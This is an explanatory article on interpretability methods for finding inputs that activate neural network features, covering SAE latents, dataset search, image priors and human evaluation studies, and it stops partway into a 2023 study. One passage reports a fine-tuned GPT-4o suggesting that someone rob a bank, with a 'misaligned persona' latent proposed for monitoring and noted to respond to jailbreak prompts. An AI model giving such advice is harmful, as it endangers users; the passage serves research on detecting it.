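# Synthesizing natural inputs that activate a model's internal features

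## Driving a feature and judging whether the input is natural

A neural network turns its input, such as an image, a text or a program, into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces an output. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its older methods is to pick a single number and look for inputs that make it large. If every such input mentions a bridge, the number probably has something to do with bridges. Researchers can search for these inputs in an existing collection or construct them. Constructed inputs are often strange, such as images full of fine noise, strings of unrelated words, or programs nobody would write. It is often unclear whether conclusions about the number drawn from such inputs are true.

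### Features and SAE latents

A feature is a quantity, computed inside a model, that someone wants to interpret. The simplest example is the output of one neuron. A feature can also be the strength of a direction in activation space, which is calculated by treating a layer's outputs as one vector and taking its dot product with a chosen vector of the same dimension. Directions are useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

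Many of the directions that researchers now study come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active directions out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million directions. Given an activation vector a, the SAE computes the strength of direction i as

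fᵢ(a) = max(0, wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights. It then rebuilds a by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalizes the error of the reconstruction and also the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. On an average token (a word or a piece of one) fewer than 300 directions were active, and the reconstruction still accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Each fᵢ is an SAE latent.

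After training, an SAE's latents have index numbers but no labels. To find out what latent 31,164,353 in their largest SAE represented, Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts in their dataset that activated it most. Those texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

Later work can depend heavily on a label of this kind. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a latent in GPT-4o that became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, the same training that led the model to suggest that someone short of money rob a bank. The researchers read the pretraining documents that activated the latent most strongly and found quotations from a war criminal, a scheming character in fan fiction and a misogynist. They named it the "misaligned persona" latent and propose monitoring such latents for early warning of misbehaviour, so a wrong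 label would make the warnings misleading.

### Searching a dataset

Both teams used dataset search. They ran the model over a corpus, recorded the feature's activation on each text, and kept the texts with the highest values, called the top dataset examples. Now a language model often reads the texts instead. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical pipeline, in which researchers sample a few documents from across the feature's range of activations and ask a language model to describe the feature in 10 to 20 tokens. The language model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

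Dataset search has several advantages. One pass over the corpus finds examples for thousands of features, including weakly and moderately activating examples as well as extreme ones. Every example is also natural, since somebody wrote it for reasons unrelated to the feature.

However, the corpus may lack the input that would show what the feature responds to. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to "i.e." and to "for example". The combination "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than either phrase alone, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. People rarely write "i.e. for example", and the dataset search did not find it. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out in *ADAPT*, researchers also usually search a smaller corpus than the one the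 model trained on, so even text the model saw in training can be missing.

The other weakness is that a corpus search cannot separate properties that occur together in the corpus. If all the texts on some subject happen to be in German, the top examples fit a feature for the subject and a feature for German equally well. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a model trained on image captions, one part of which predicted what the captioned scene looked like. For one neuron in that part, the five-word sequence in the corpus with the highest activation, 48.44, was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers". Captions are mostly grammatical, so a corpus search can make a neuron appear to need connecting words such as "a" and "and". Poerner and colleagues then constructed a sequence for the same neuron, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich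 pizzas" (the misspelling was in the model's dictionary). It had no connecting words, and its activation was a third higher, at 64.46. The neuron apparently responds to food words and ignores the rest, which the grammatical captions alone could not have shown.

### Three ways to construct an input

Activation maximization is the search for an input that makes a chosen feature as active as possible. The resulting inputs are called feature visualizations. Networks are differentiable, so the classic method computes the gradient, which is how much the feature's activation would rise if each number in the input rose slightly. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the activation. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, so token searches mostly use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then run the model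 to see which of them work. Following the gradient does not keep the input realistic. For images, Olah and colleagues describe the usual result as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", dominated by fine-grained patterns that do not occur in photographs.

Programs allow a different approach because programming languages have explicit grammars. A grammar is a list of rules, for instance that a statement may be an assignment or a conditional, and that a conditional consists of a test and a body. Grammar-constrained search builds each candidate program by choosing among these rules. It then repeatedly changes some of the choices, runs the model on the resulting programs, and keeps those with the highest activation. The search needs no gradient, and every candidate parses. Researchers have applied it to CuBERT, a language model for source code, using grammatical evolution, which evolves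 a population of candidates.

The third option is to have a language model write the inputs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the writing model a description of an SAE latent and asks for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words, in natural and grammatical English, that should activate it strongly. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an AI agent receives a concept and must find the latent that matches it. The agent submits up to 64 of its own texts per request, gets back the activations and ranks, revises its texts and eventually commits to one latent. This approach produces readable text with almost no extra effort, but the writing model tries what the description suggests, and a description drawn from ordinary examples will rarely suggest a phrase like "i.e. for example".

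### Valid, natural, faithful

A probe input is any image, text or program, from any source, that someone feeds to a model to learn about a feature. People praise probe inputs as "realistic" or "meaningful", but they use these words loosely to cover at least three separate properties.

An input is valid if it follows the formal rules of its medium. A program, for example, must at least parse. Validity is a very weak requirement for images, since any grid of pixel values is an image.

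Naturalness is how probable an input is under the natural distribution, the range and frequency of inputs that the model's users or builders intend it to process. An input that is very improbable under that distribution is off-distribution. Naturalness is different from validity. The Python line `x = ----1 if [] else {}` is valid, since it parses, runs and sets x to an empty dictionary, but practically no programmer would write it. Invalid code can also be natural, such as a snippet with a missing bracket on a forum where beginners ask for help. Naturalness always depends on the dataset or use being considered. For text, researchers usually estimate it as fluency, measured by the average negative log-probability a language model assigns to each token (the cross-entropy), where lower means more predictable.

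A probe input is faithful if what it suggests about the feature holds for the feature's behaviour on natural inputs. Natural inputs are not automatically faithful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran dataset search on neuron 221 in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. In a corpus of questions from Quora, the top examples asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences that opened with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Each corpus on its own would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been different.

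"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Random directions looked about as meaningful as neurons, with annotators agreeing on a pattern for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons. Part of the paper's explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so a direction can line up with a concept in one region but not in another. OpenAI's persona latent has a milder version of the problem. Villains' speeches activate it most in the pretraining data, but in the GPT-4o version fine-tuned for ChatGPT, it responds most strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona.

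Top examples can also mislead within a single corpus, because they show only the feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that most of the latent's activations occur on text unrelated to the bridge.

The opposite error is to assume that a latent is active on every text that shares what its examples have in common. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model 15 activating snippets for each latent, asking for ten new texts of the same kind, and counting how many activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored high on interpretability, only 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new texts do not seem to explain these results, since human judges rated 79% of a sample of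 the texts that failed to activate their latent "indistinguishable" from the real activating examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A latent's top examples do not show whether it has this problem.

### Two questions a probe input may answer

Someone studying a feature may want to know what it does on ordinary data, or what it can do on any input at all. Much of the disagreement over strange-looking probe inputs seems to come from confusing these two questions.

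The constructed food sequence shows that the neuron can be very active without any grammar. But it is very unlike the captions that normally reach the neuron, which are not strings of bare nouns with "fangs" at the front. Likewise, "i.e. for example" is informative about the neuron's mechanism but is a very poor example of what usually activates it.

Which question matters depends on the job. An engineer labelling latents to monitor a deployed model mostly needs to answer the first. An auditor who expects hostile users needs to answer the second, because those users may write unnatural text. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) draws nearly the same distinction in its advice on how strongly to push a search toward realistic inputs. Pushing too hard can hide the faults that someone checking a model is looking for. If the goal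 is instead to learn what a correctly recognized concept looks like, too weak a push can produce an input that is far from the data and does not represent the concept.

There is a mathematical reason for caution about the first question. A feature visualization approximates the point where a function reaches its maximum, and a maximum constrains the rest of the function very little. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) proves a version of this for neural networks. Knowing exactly where a unit's highest and lowest activations occur, and how large they are, does not guarantee being able to predict whether its activation on another input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for networks in general, so a visualization may still be faithful for a particular unit, but someone has to check.

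### What the search maximizes

Most of these searches fit one formula. For a feature f and an input x, the search maximizes

score(x) = f(x) + λ log p(x)

Here p(x) is an estimate of how probable x is under the natural distribution, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the prior, which favours natural inputs. With λ at zero, the search maximizes activation alone. With a very large λ, it returns the most probable input it can find, almost regardless of how strongly that input activates the feature. A prior can also be a hard constraint, such as a grammar.

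In the special case where f is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a class given x, λ has a principled value of 1. The score is then the log of the joint probability of the input and the class, and the optimum is the most probable input for that class. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) and Montavon and colleagues both write activation maximization this way. No value of λ is similarly justified for a hidden neuron, because the scale of its output is arbitrary. In many networks, doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights applied to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but a search with the same λ would then stray further from the data. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance and instead searched with a range of values at once.

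An example with two variables shows what is at stake. Let

f = x₁ + 3x₂

and suppose that in natural data x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, while x₂ is independent of it and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The density of x₁ is flat inside its interval and zero outside, so the prior has no effect on x₁ until the edge, and the search pushes it to x₁ = 1. For x₂, the log-density is −x₂²/(2 × 0.1²), or −50x₂², plus a constant. The search therefore maximizes 3x₂ − 50λx₂². Setting the derivative 3 − 100λx₂ to zero gives x₂ = 0.03/λ.

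| λ | x₂ at the optimum | Standard deviations from the mean | f | Share of f due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 90% |

At λ = 1 the optimum is an ordinary input in which x₁ accounts for nearly all of f. At λ = 0.1 the optimum is unusual, but a large dataset would contain similar values of x₂. At λ = 0.01 the value of x₂ is 30 standard deviations from the mean, where the density is about 10¹⁹⁵ times lower than at the mean, so no dataset will ever contain it. The highest f among a million natural inputs would be around 2.2, while the search has reached 10.

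On natural data, x₂ hardly varies and x₁ accounts for 79% of the variance in f, but anyone given that last input would conclude that f is a detector for x₂. With the weak prior, the search returned a direction in which natural inputs barely differ, because f is steep along it. The same input does correctly show what can drive f. Per unit, f responds three times as strongly to x₂ as to x₁, and a person free to set x₂ could drive f as high as they liked. A researcher who saw only the result for λ = 1 could easily miss that.

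An image has thousands of directions that behave like x₂. They are fine patterns that barely vary across photographs, and an unconstrained search can exploit all of them at once. This is one plausible reason its results look like noise.

With a stronger prior, as with dataset search, the input can include things that f ignores but that usually accompany what it responds to. Suppose the example has a third variable, x₃, which f ignores but which nearly always equals x₁ in natural data. Setting x₃ to match x₁ doesn't lower the activation, so for any λ above zero the optimum has x₃ close to 1 as well, and the finished input displays x₃ as prominently as x₁. Olah and colleagues raise this problem for the most photorealistic feature visualizations, which rely on a learned model of real images. They say it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

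## Optimised images and the priors that make them look natural

Activation maximization on images takes only a few lines of code. The program fills an image x with random noise, works backward through the network to find the gradient of the activation f(x), changes the image by

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step, and starts again with the new image. Hundreds or thousands of repetitions are normal. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this finds only a local maximum. The search climbs whichever peak lies near its starting noise, and the user has to choose η and decide when to stop.

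The user also has to choose f. It can be one neuron at one position in the image, a whole channel (the same neuron applied at every position) or the output for a class such as "candle". For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit, which is the class's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. A search can raise the probability just by making the other classes less likely, without adding anything that looks like a candle.

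### Why the plain search returns noise

Part of the noise comes from the way networks shrink images. Many use strided convolutions, in which a small filter skips pixels as it moves. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixel 4 only once. In two dimensions, it covers some pixels four times and others once. Pixels covered more often tend to have larger gradients, so the gradient contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what the unit detects, and every update adds a little of that pattern to the image. Pooling layers have a similar effect. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say that they don't fully understand the noise.

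The training data probably matters too. Strong pixel-by-pixel alternation is rare in photographs, so training does little to make the network less sensitive to it, and f can be as steep in that direction as it was along x₂ in the earlier example.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the search method from "Feature Visualization" on a vision transformer (ViT) to make images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the images had far more energy in fine detail than the photographs did. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG, which may be why methods that worked well in 2017 later stopped working.

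### Smoothing and random transformations

The simplest remedy is to penalize fine detail directly. A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts a multiple of the sum from the objective. Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect. Both methods also suppress edges, which are common in photographs and which many units detect.

Random transformations are more selective. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The search therefore maximizes the average activation over slightly different copies of the image. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so a pattern that raises the activation in one copy tends to lower it in the next. An eye or a wheel remains recognizable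 after the shift.

Olah and colleagues also changed the variables that the search adjusts. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). They ran gradient ascent on the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that broad and fine waves carry equal energy in natural images. This slows the growth of fine detail. The new variables leave the peaks of f where they were but change which peak the search reaches. The researchers could not tell whether the change acted as a prior or only sped up the search.

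None of these constraints contains information about objects, so if a wheel appears in the result, it almost certainly came from the network under study. The images can still mislead. Optimising an image for one GoogLeNet unit produced eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit was mostly responding to fur texture, and its top dataset examples included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Olah and colleagues warn, however, that the reward for differences can itself make unrelated eyes appear.

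Weak priors remain useful in new settings. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied them to SAE latents inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They ran gradient ascent on the compressed version of the image that the model works with, starting from a picture made by amplifying the latent during generation. Without such a starting picture, optimisation produced only noise for every channel and latent they tried. With one, optimising a latent whose top dataset examples shared no object or texture produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The examples shared this diagonal composition, but their varied subjects made it hard to notice.

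### Searching through an image generator

A stronger remedy is to let the search produce only images that a generator can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a network G that turns a list of numbers, the code y, into an image. Its developers had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of the classifier CaffeNet, while a second network tried to tell the reconstructions from real photographs. The search leaves G alone and adjusts only the code, maximizing

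f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each entry of the code between zero and a limit based on the values that real images produce, which improved the pictures substantially.

The results looked almost like photographs, which nobody had achieved with hand-designed penalties. A generator trained on ImageNet also worked well for a network trained to classify places. It worked less well for networks built differently from CaffeNet, producing worse images for GoogLeNet and the worst for ResNet.

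Nguyen and colleagues argue for synthesis using the example of a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, which can't show whether a unit responds to the mower or the grass. If an image synthesized for the lawn mower unit contains grass, they say, "we can be more confident" that the unit has learned to use grass. This inference depends on the unit causing the grass to appear, but a generator trained on photographs might add grass under a mower whether or not the unit responds to it.

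### MACO: natural frequencies without a generator

Fel and colleagues rejected generators for this reason, since no one can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, uses a much simpler fact about photographs. It computes the average magnitude r of each wave over a set of natural images, fixes the magnitudes at those values, and searches only over the phases φ:

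φ* = argmax E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over transformations. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the fine waves cannot grow, however steep f is along them, and there is no λ to tune. Fixing the magnitudes makes images only slightly less recognizable, because people recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO needs only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image.

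Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier search from "Feature Visualization". Six other classifiers recognized 48% to 84% of the class images that MACO made for a ViT, and 25% to 62% of those made by the older method. In a study with 174 participants, MACO's images helped people predict a unit's response better than the older method's images did.

An ablation on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from. The researchers removed parts of the method one after another and scored the resulting visualizations on two measures. The first is their distance from real photographs of the class in the network's own activation space. The second, FID, compares the visualizations as a group with real photographs. Lower is better for both.

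| Search | Distance from class photographs | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| without the mask that hides unimportant areas | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier search | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier search without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without crops and noise, MACO's images are about as far from photographs as those of the Fourier search without transformations, and their FID is slightly worse. Fixing the magnitudes therefore does little for naturalness unless crops and noise are added. But these also lower activation, since removing both more than doubles the logit. Fel and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off, although full MACO beats the full Fourier search on both activation and naturalness.

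The constraint is also slightly unnatural. A photograph of a chain-link fence has much more energy than average at the spacing of the links, and a search that holds every magnitude at the average cannot reproduce this. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization, such as one that exposes a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

### VITAL: matching reference images

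*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes a set of real reference images and searches for a new image that produces a similar distribution of activations in the network's intermediate layers, instead of maximizing the activation. The references are 50 random photographs of the class being visualized or, for an inner neuron, the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

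The loss compares sorted values. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1, 4 and 0 at four positions in the generated image, while the references, sorted and averaged, give 3, 1, 0 and 0. VITAL pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The target for 5 is then 3, the target for 4 is 1, and the other two targets are 0. The mean squared error is (4 + 9 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3.5. In general, VITAL minimizes

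Σ mean (z − zʳ)² + α₁ TV(x) + α₂ ‖x‖

where the sum runs over the chosen layers, z holds the generated image's activations, zʳ holds the reference values in matching rank order, and TV is total variation. An image tiled with dog faces has too many high values in the face channels, so the loss pushes most of the faces out. However, the loss ignores where the activations occur. This fits the method's typical failures, which include ambulances and other objects with complicated layouts.

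For inner neurons, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target neuron's output. For example, an ear detector's reference patches may contain a lot of background, which activates many channels in earlier layers. The relevance scores are meant to keep the activations caused by the ear and discard the rest.

Görgün and colleagues tested class images for the classifier ResNet50. The last column below uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text and was not used to make the images. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also matches the statistics of activations from real images.

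| Method | ResNet50 gives the intended class | FID | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier search | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69% |

MACO's 29% is surprisingly low, given that Fel and colleagues had reported that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a different version of ResNet. The two groups used different networks and resolutions, and MACO seems sensitive to such choices. Görgün and colleagues measured only 2% at a higher resolution.

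The CLIP score, the most impressive number in the table, measures whether an image looks like its class. A search that returned one of the reference photographs would score about 69% without revealing anything new about the network.

The results for 90 inner neurons are more informative about the features themselves. Görgün and colleagues compared each neuron's response to the synthetic images with its response to the 50 real images that activated it most. A score of 0.5 means that neither group activates the neuron more. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier search 0.31 and MACO 0.26. At least with these settings, images from the Fourier search and MACO, which are designed to maximize activation, usually activated the neurons less than the real images did. Images from VITAL, which is not designed to maximize activation, roughly equalled the real ones.

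### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new, realistic picture. Since 2024, researchers have used these models as priors in two ways.

One approach is to search for a text prompt. In *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), the language model BERT fills in blanks in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and a classifier processes the image. The gradient passes back through all three models to a few adjustable vectors that influence BERT's choice of words. The output includes readable words as well as images.

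DEXTER generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how reliably they activated the class. For the 15 classes in which the classifier relies on the object itself, DEXTER scored 87.9 and a prompt containing just the class name scored 86.4. Stable Diffusion could already produce these objects from their names, so DEXTER's search added almost nothing. The search helped much more for the 15 classes in which the classifier relies on things that merely accompany the object, where DEXTER scored 63.0 and the class name scored 43.1. These are also the classes where an explanation is most useful. For "dog sled", for example, none of the classifier's five most important features included a sled.

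The alternative is to guide the diffusion process itself, without words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method of this kind called EnergyDPS. It aims to draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β f(x))

where p is the diffusion model's distribution. The logarithm of the right-hand side is log p(x) + βf(x), which is the usual objective with λ = 1/β, multiplied by a constant. The difference is that EnergyDPS draws samples and does not look for the single best image. In high dimensions this matters a great deal. If an image had 10,000 independent pixel values, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would be uniform grey, but practically every sample would be full of variation. The peak of a distribution can look nothing like its typical members.

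At each denoising step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the feature's gradient for that estimate and uses it to adjust the current image. The exact correction can't be computed, so the samples only approximate q. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on features that a variant of an SAE extracted from the vision model DINOv3. They tuned MACO, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method, to reach similar activations on 100 random features. EnergyDPS did best on two automatic measures of image quality. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the size of its lead varied. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The study did not check whether the concepts were correct.

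Prompts did worse on these features than on classes. For one feature, the best image from DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Many internal features may have no short description that a diffusion model can draw. DiffExplainer did reach high activations, but its images often showed different things from the top dataset examples. Zhou and colleagues consider this a weakness, but an image that strongly activates a feature is evidence about the feature even when it doesn't resemble those examples.

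### Does the prior supply the content?

The grass in the lawn mower image could have come from the unit or from the generator, and reference images create the same ambiguity. If nearly all photographs of mowers show grass, so do VITAL's references, and synthesis reintroduces the correlation between mowers and grass that it was supposed to remove.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that the global structure in their images does not come from the generator. They also found that their images and those made with hand-designed priors often showed a hidden neuron detecting the same thing. Since the two kinds of prior have little in common, this is good evidence that the main subject of an image reflects what the neuron detects. But their claim about structure is harder to accept in full, because at least some of the coherence depended on the generator. When they compared generators on the same unit,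 those that worked from CaffeNet's convolutional layers typically produced repeated fragments, while those that worked from its later, fully connected layers produced coherent objects.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much of a picture a prior can determine. They added a second goal to EnergyDPS, matching a caption that described a great white shark underwater. As they increased this goal's weight, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the pictures' content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against prompts and other outside goals, but the natural-image prior is also a goal with no connection to the feature. If such different pictures can produce nearly the same activation, the activation alone does not explain most of what a picture contains.

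Zhou and colleagues also replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces. They kept the same features, several of which look like candles, mesh or tennis scenes in the paper's illustrations. One quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the other barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort explanations. More worryingly, the faces-only version still beat MACO, which scored 0.42 and 4.49, so measures of image quality evidently cannot detect a badly chosen prior.

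VITAL's ablations support the same conclusion. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs of other classes to the references. CLIP's recognition of the resulting images fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, while ResNet50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the intended class. The researchers stress that the images remained far more recognizable than those of older methods. But the references clearly changed how the images looked, and this change was not visible in ResNet50's classifications.

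VITAL addresses this problem with relevance scores, which seem to help. In class images for the agaric mushroom, adding the scores left mainly the cap. Without them, the image included parts such as the stem, which ResNet50 apparently doesn't use. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between what people find understandable and what the network relies on, and they normally leave the scores out when generating class images. Some of the content that makes those images recognizable may therefore be irrelevant to the classifier.

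Carnemolla and colleagues tested for leakage by starting DEXTER's search with misleading words, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger". The search still recovered features of the correct class. This shows that a bad start does not determine the main subject, but it can't rule out that Stable Diffusion adds the same scenery to any tiger. The latents studied by Szokalski and Modrzejewski provide a better check on the influence of a starting image. For one latent, the starting pictures were mostly plain grey-blue, and the search turned them into human figures at two of the three stages of generation examined, so the figures can't have come from the starting pictures. At the third stage, the result stayed plain and the activation was low.

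A prior can also remove content. Zhou and colleagues admit that theirs may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model, and Fel and colleagues say much the same about MACO. Researchers often choose settings by eye, which acts as another prior that doesn't appear in any formula. Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, although they found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated its neuron.

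Changing a doubtful part of an image and running the network again tests whether the unit's activation depends on that part. If replacing the grass under the mower with tarmac leaves the activation unchanged, it does not depend on the grass. In DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues instead added the most prominent visual cue from each written explanation to the image prompt and found that the classifier's activation rose.

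## Experiments on whether people learn more from synthetic or natural images

If a visualization is faithful, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. The share of correct predictions therefore measures faithfulness fairly directly, unlike scores for image quality. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly with synthetic images made by the search method that Olah and colleagues described in 2017, and compared them with the dataset images that activate the unit most.

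### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to test whether people learn more from synthetic or natural images about the inner layers of a network. They used GoogLeNet, and each trial tested one channel, whose activation was averaged over the whole image. On one side of the screen, the participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from near the top and one from the very bottom of a ranking of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activate the channel. The participant had to pick the one with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time.

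| Participants and channels | References | Correct with synthetic | Correct with natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 45 channels | nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 people, 80 channels | nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| 23 people, 80 channels | one strong | 65% | 73% |

Without any references, the experts were close to chance. They learned a good deal from synthetic images, which brought their error rate down to 18%, but more from photographs, which brought it down to 8%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and they felt more certain. Between the two experiments, the score with synthetic images fell by ten points while the score with photographs hardly changed, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

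Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in most layers, from early ones that detect stripes and colours to late ones that detect parts of objects. In the second experiment, the 10 participants who knew about networks of this kind did not do significantly better than the 13 who didn't. Olah and colleagues or the experimenters had picked nine of the first experiment's 45 channels as easy to interpret. Scores were slightly but not significantly higher on these channels, and photographs still helped more.

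Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result. They also admit that they often could not tell how participants found the right answer.

### Choosing which part of a photograph matters

A participant can do well on this task without knowing what the channel detects. If the channel responds to feathers, nearly all of its top photographs show birds, and the new photograph with the high activation probably does too, so a participant who thinks it detects birds will choose correctly. Synthetic images are supposed to avoid this problem by isolating the cause of the activation from things that usually appear with it.

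Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim, again on GoogLeNet, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, which meant working out which hidden part mattered more to the unit.

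Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time with no references and 67% with synthetic references. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66% to 67%. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The seven-point gain looks small given that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, without considering the unit, gives 63%.

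In this experiment, people learned about as much from synthetic images as from photographs, whereas photographs had done better in the 2020 task. The use of crowdworkers doesn't explain the difference, since photographs did better again when the researchers repeated the 2020 task online.

The results for the blurred photographs suggest that the task may be too insensitive. The researchers had blurred everything except the patch that mattered most to the unit, which showed people where the cause was, but these photographs helped no more than the other reference images. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points above the crowdworkers. For most units, people performed at or just above chance, and they tended to do better when the two squares' effects differed more. A square of fixed size also can't hide an eye and leave the rest of the face visible. The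 experiment doesn't support the claim that synthetic images isolate causes, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, testing 767 units with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two trained on 400 million captioned images.

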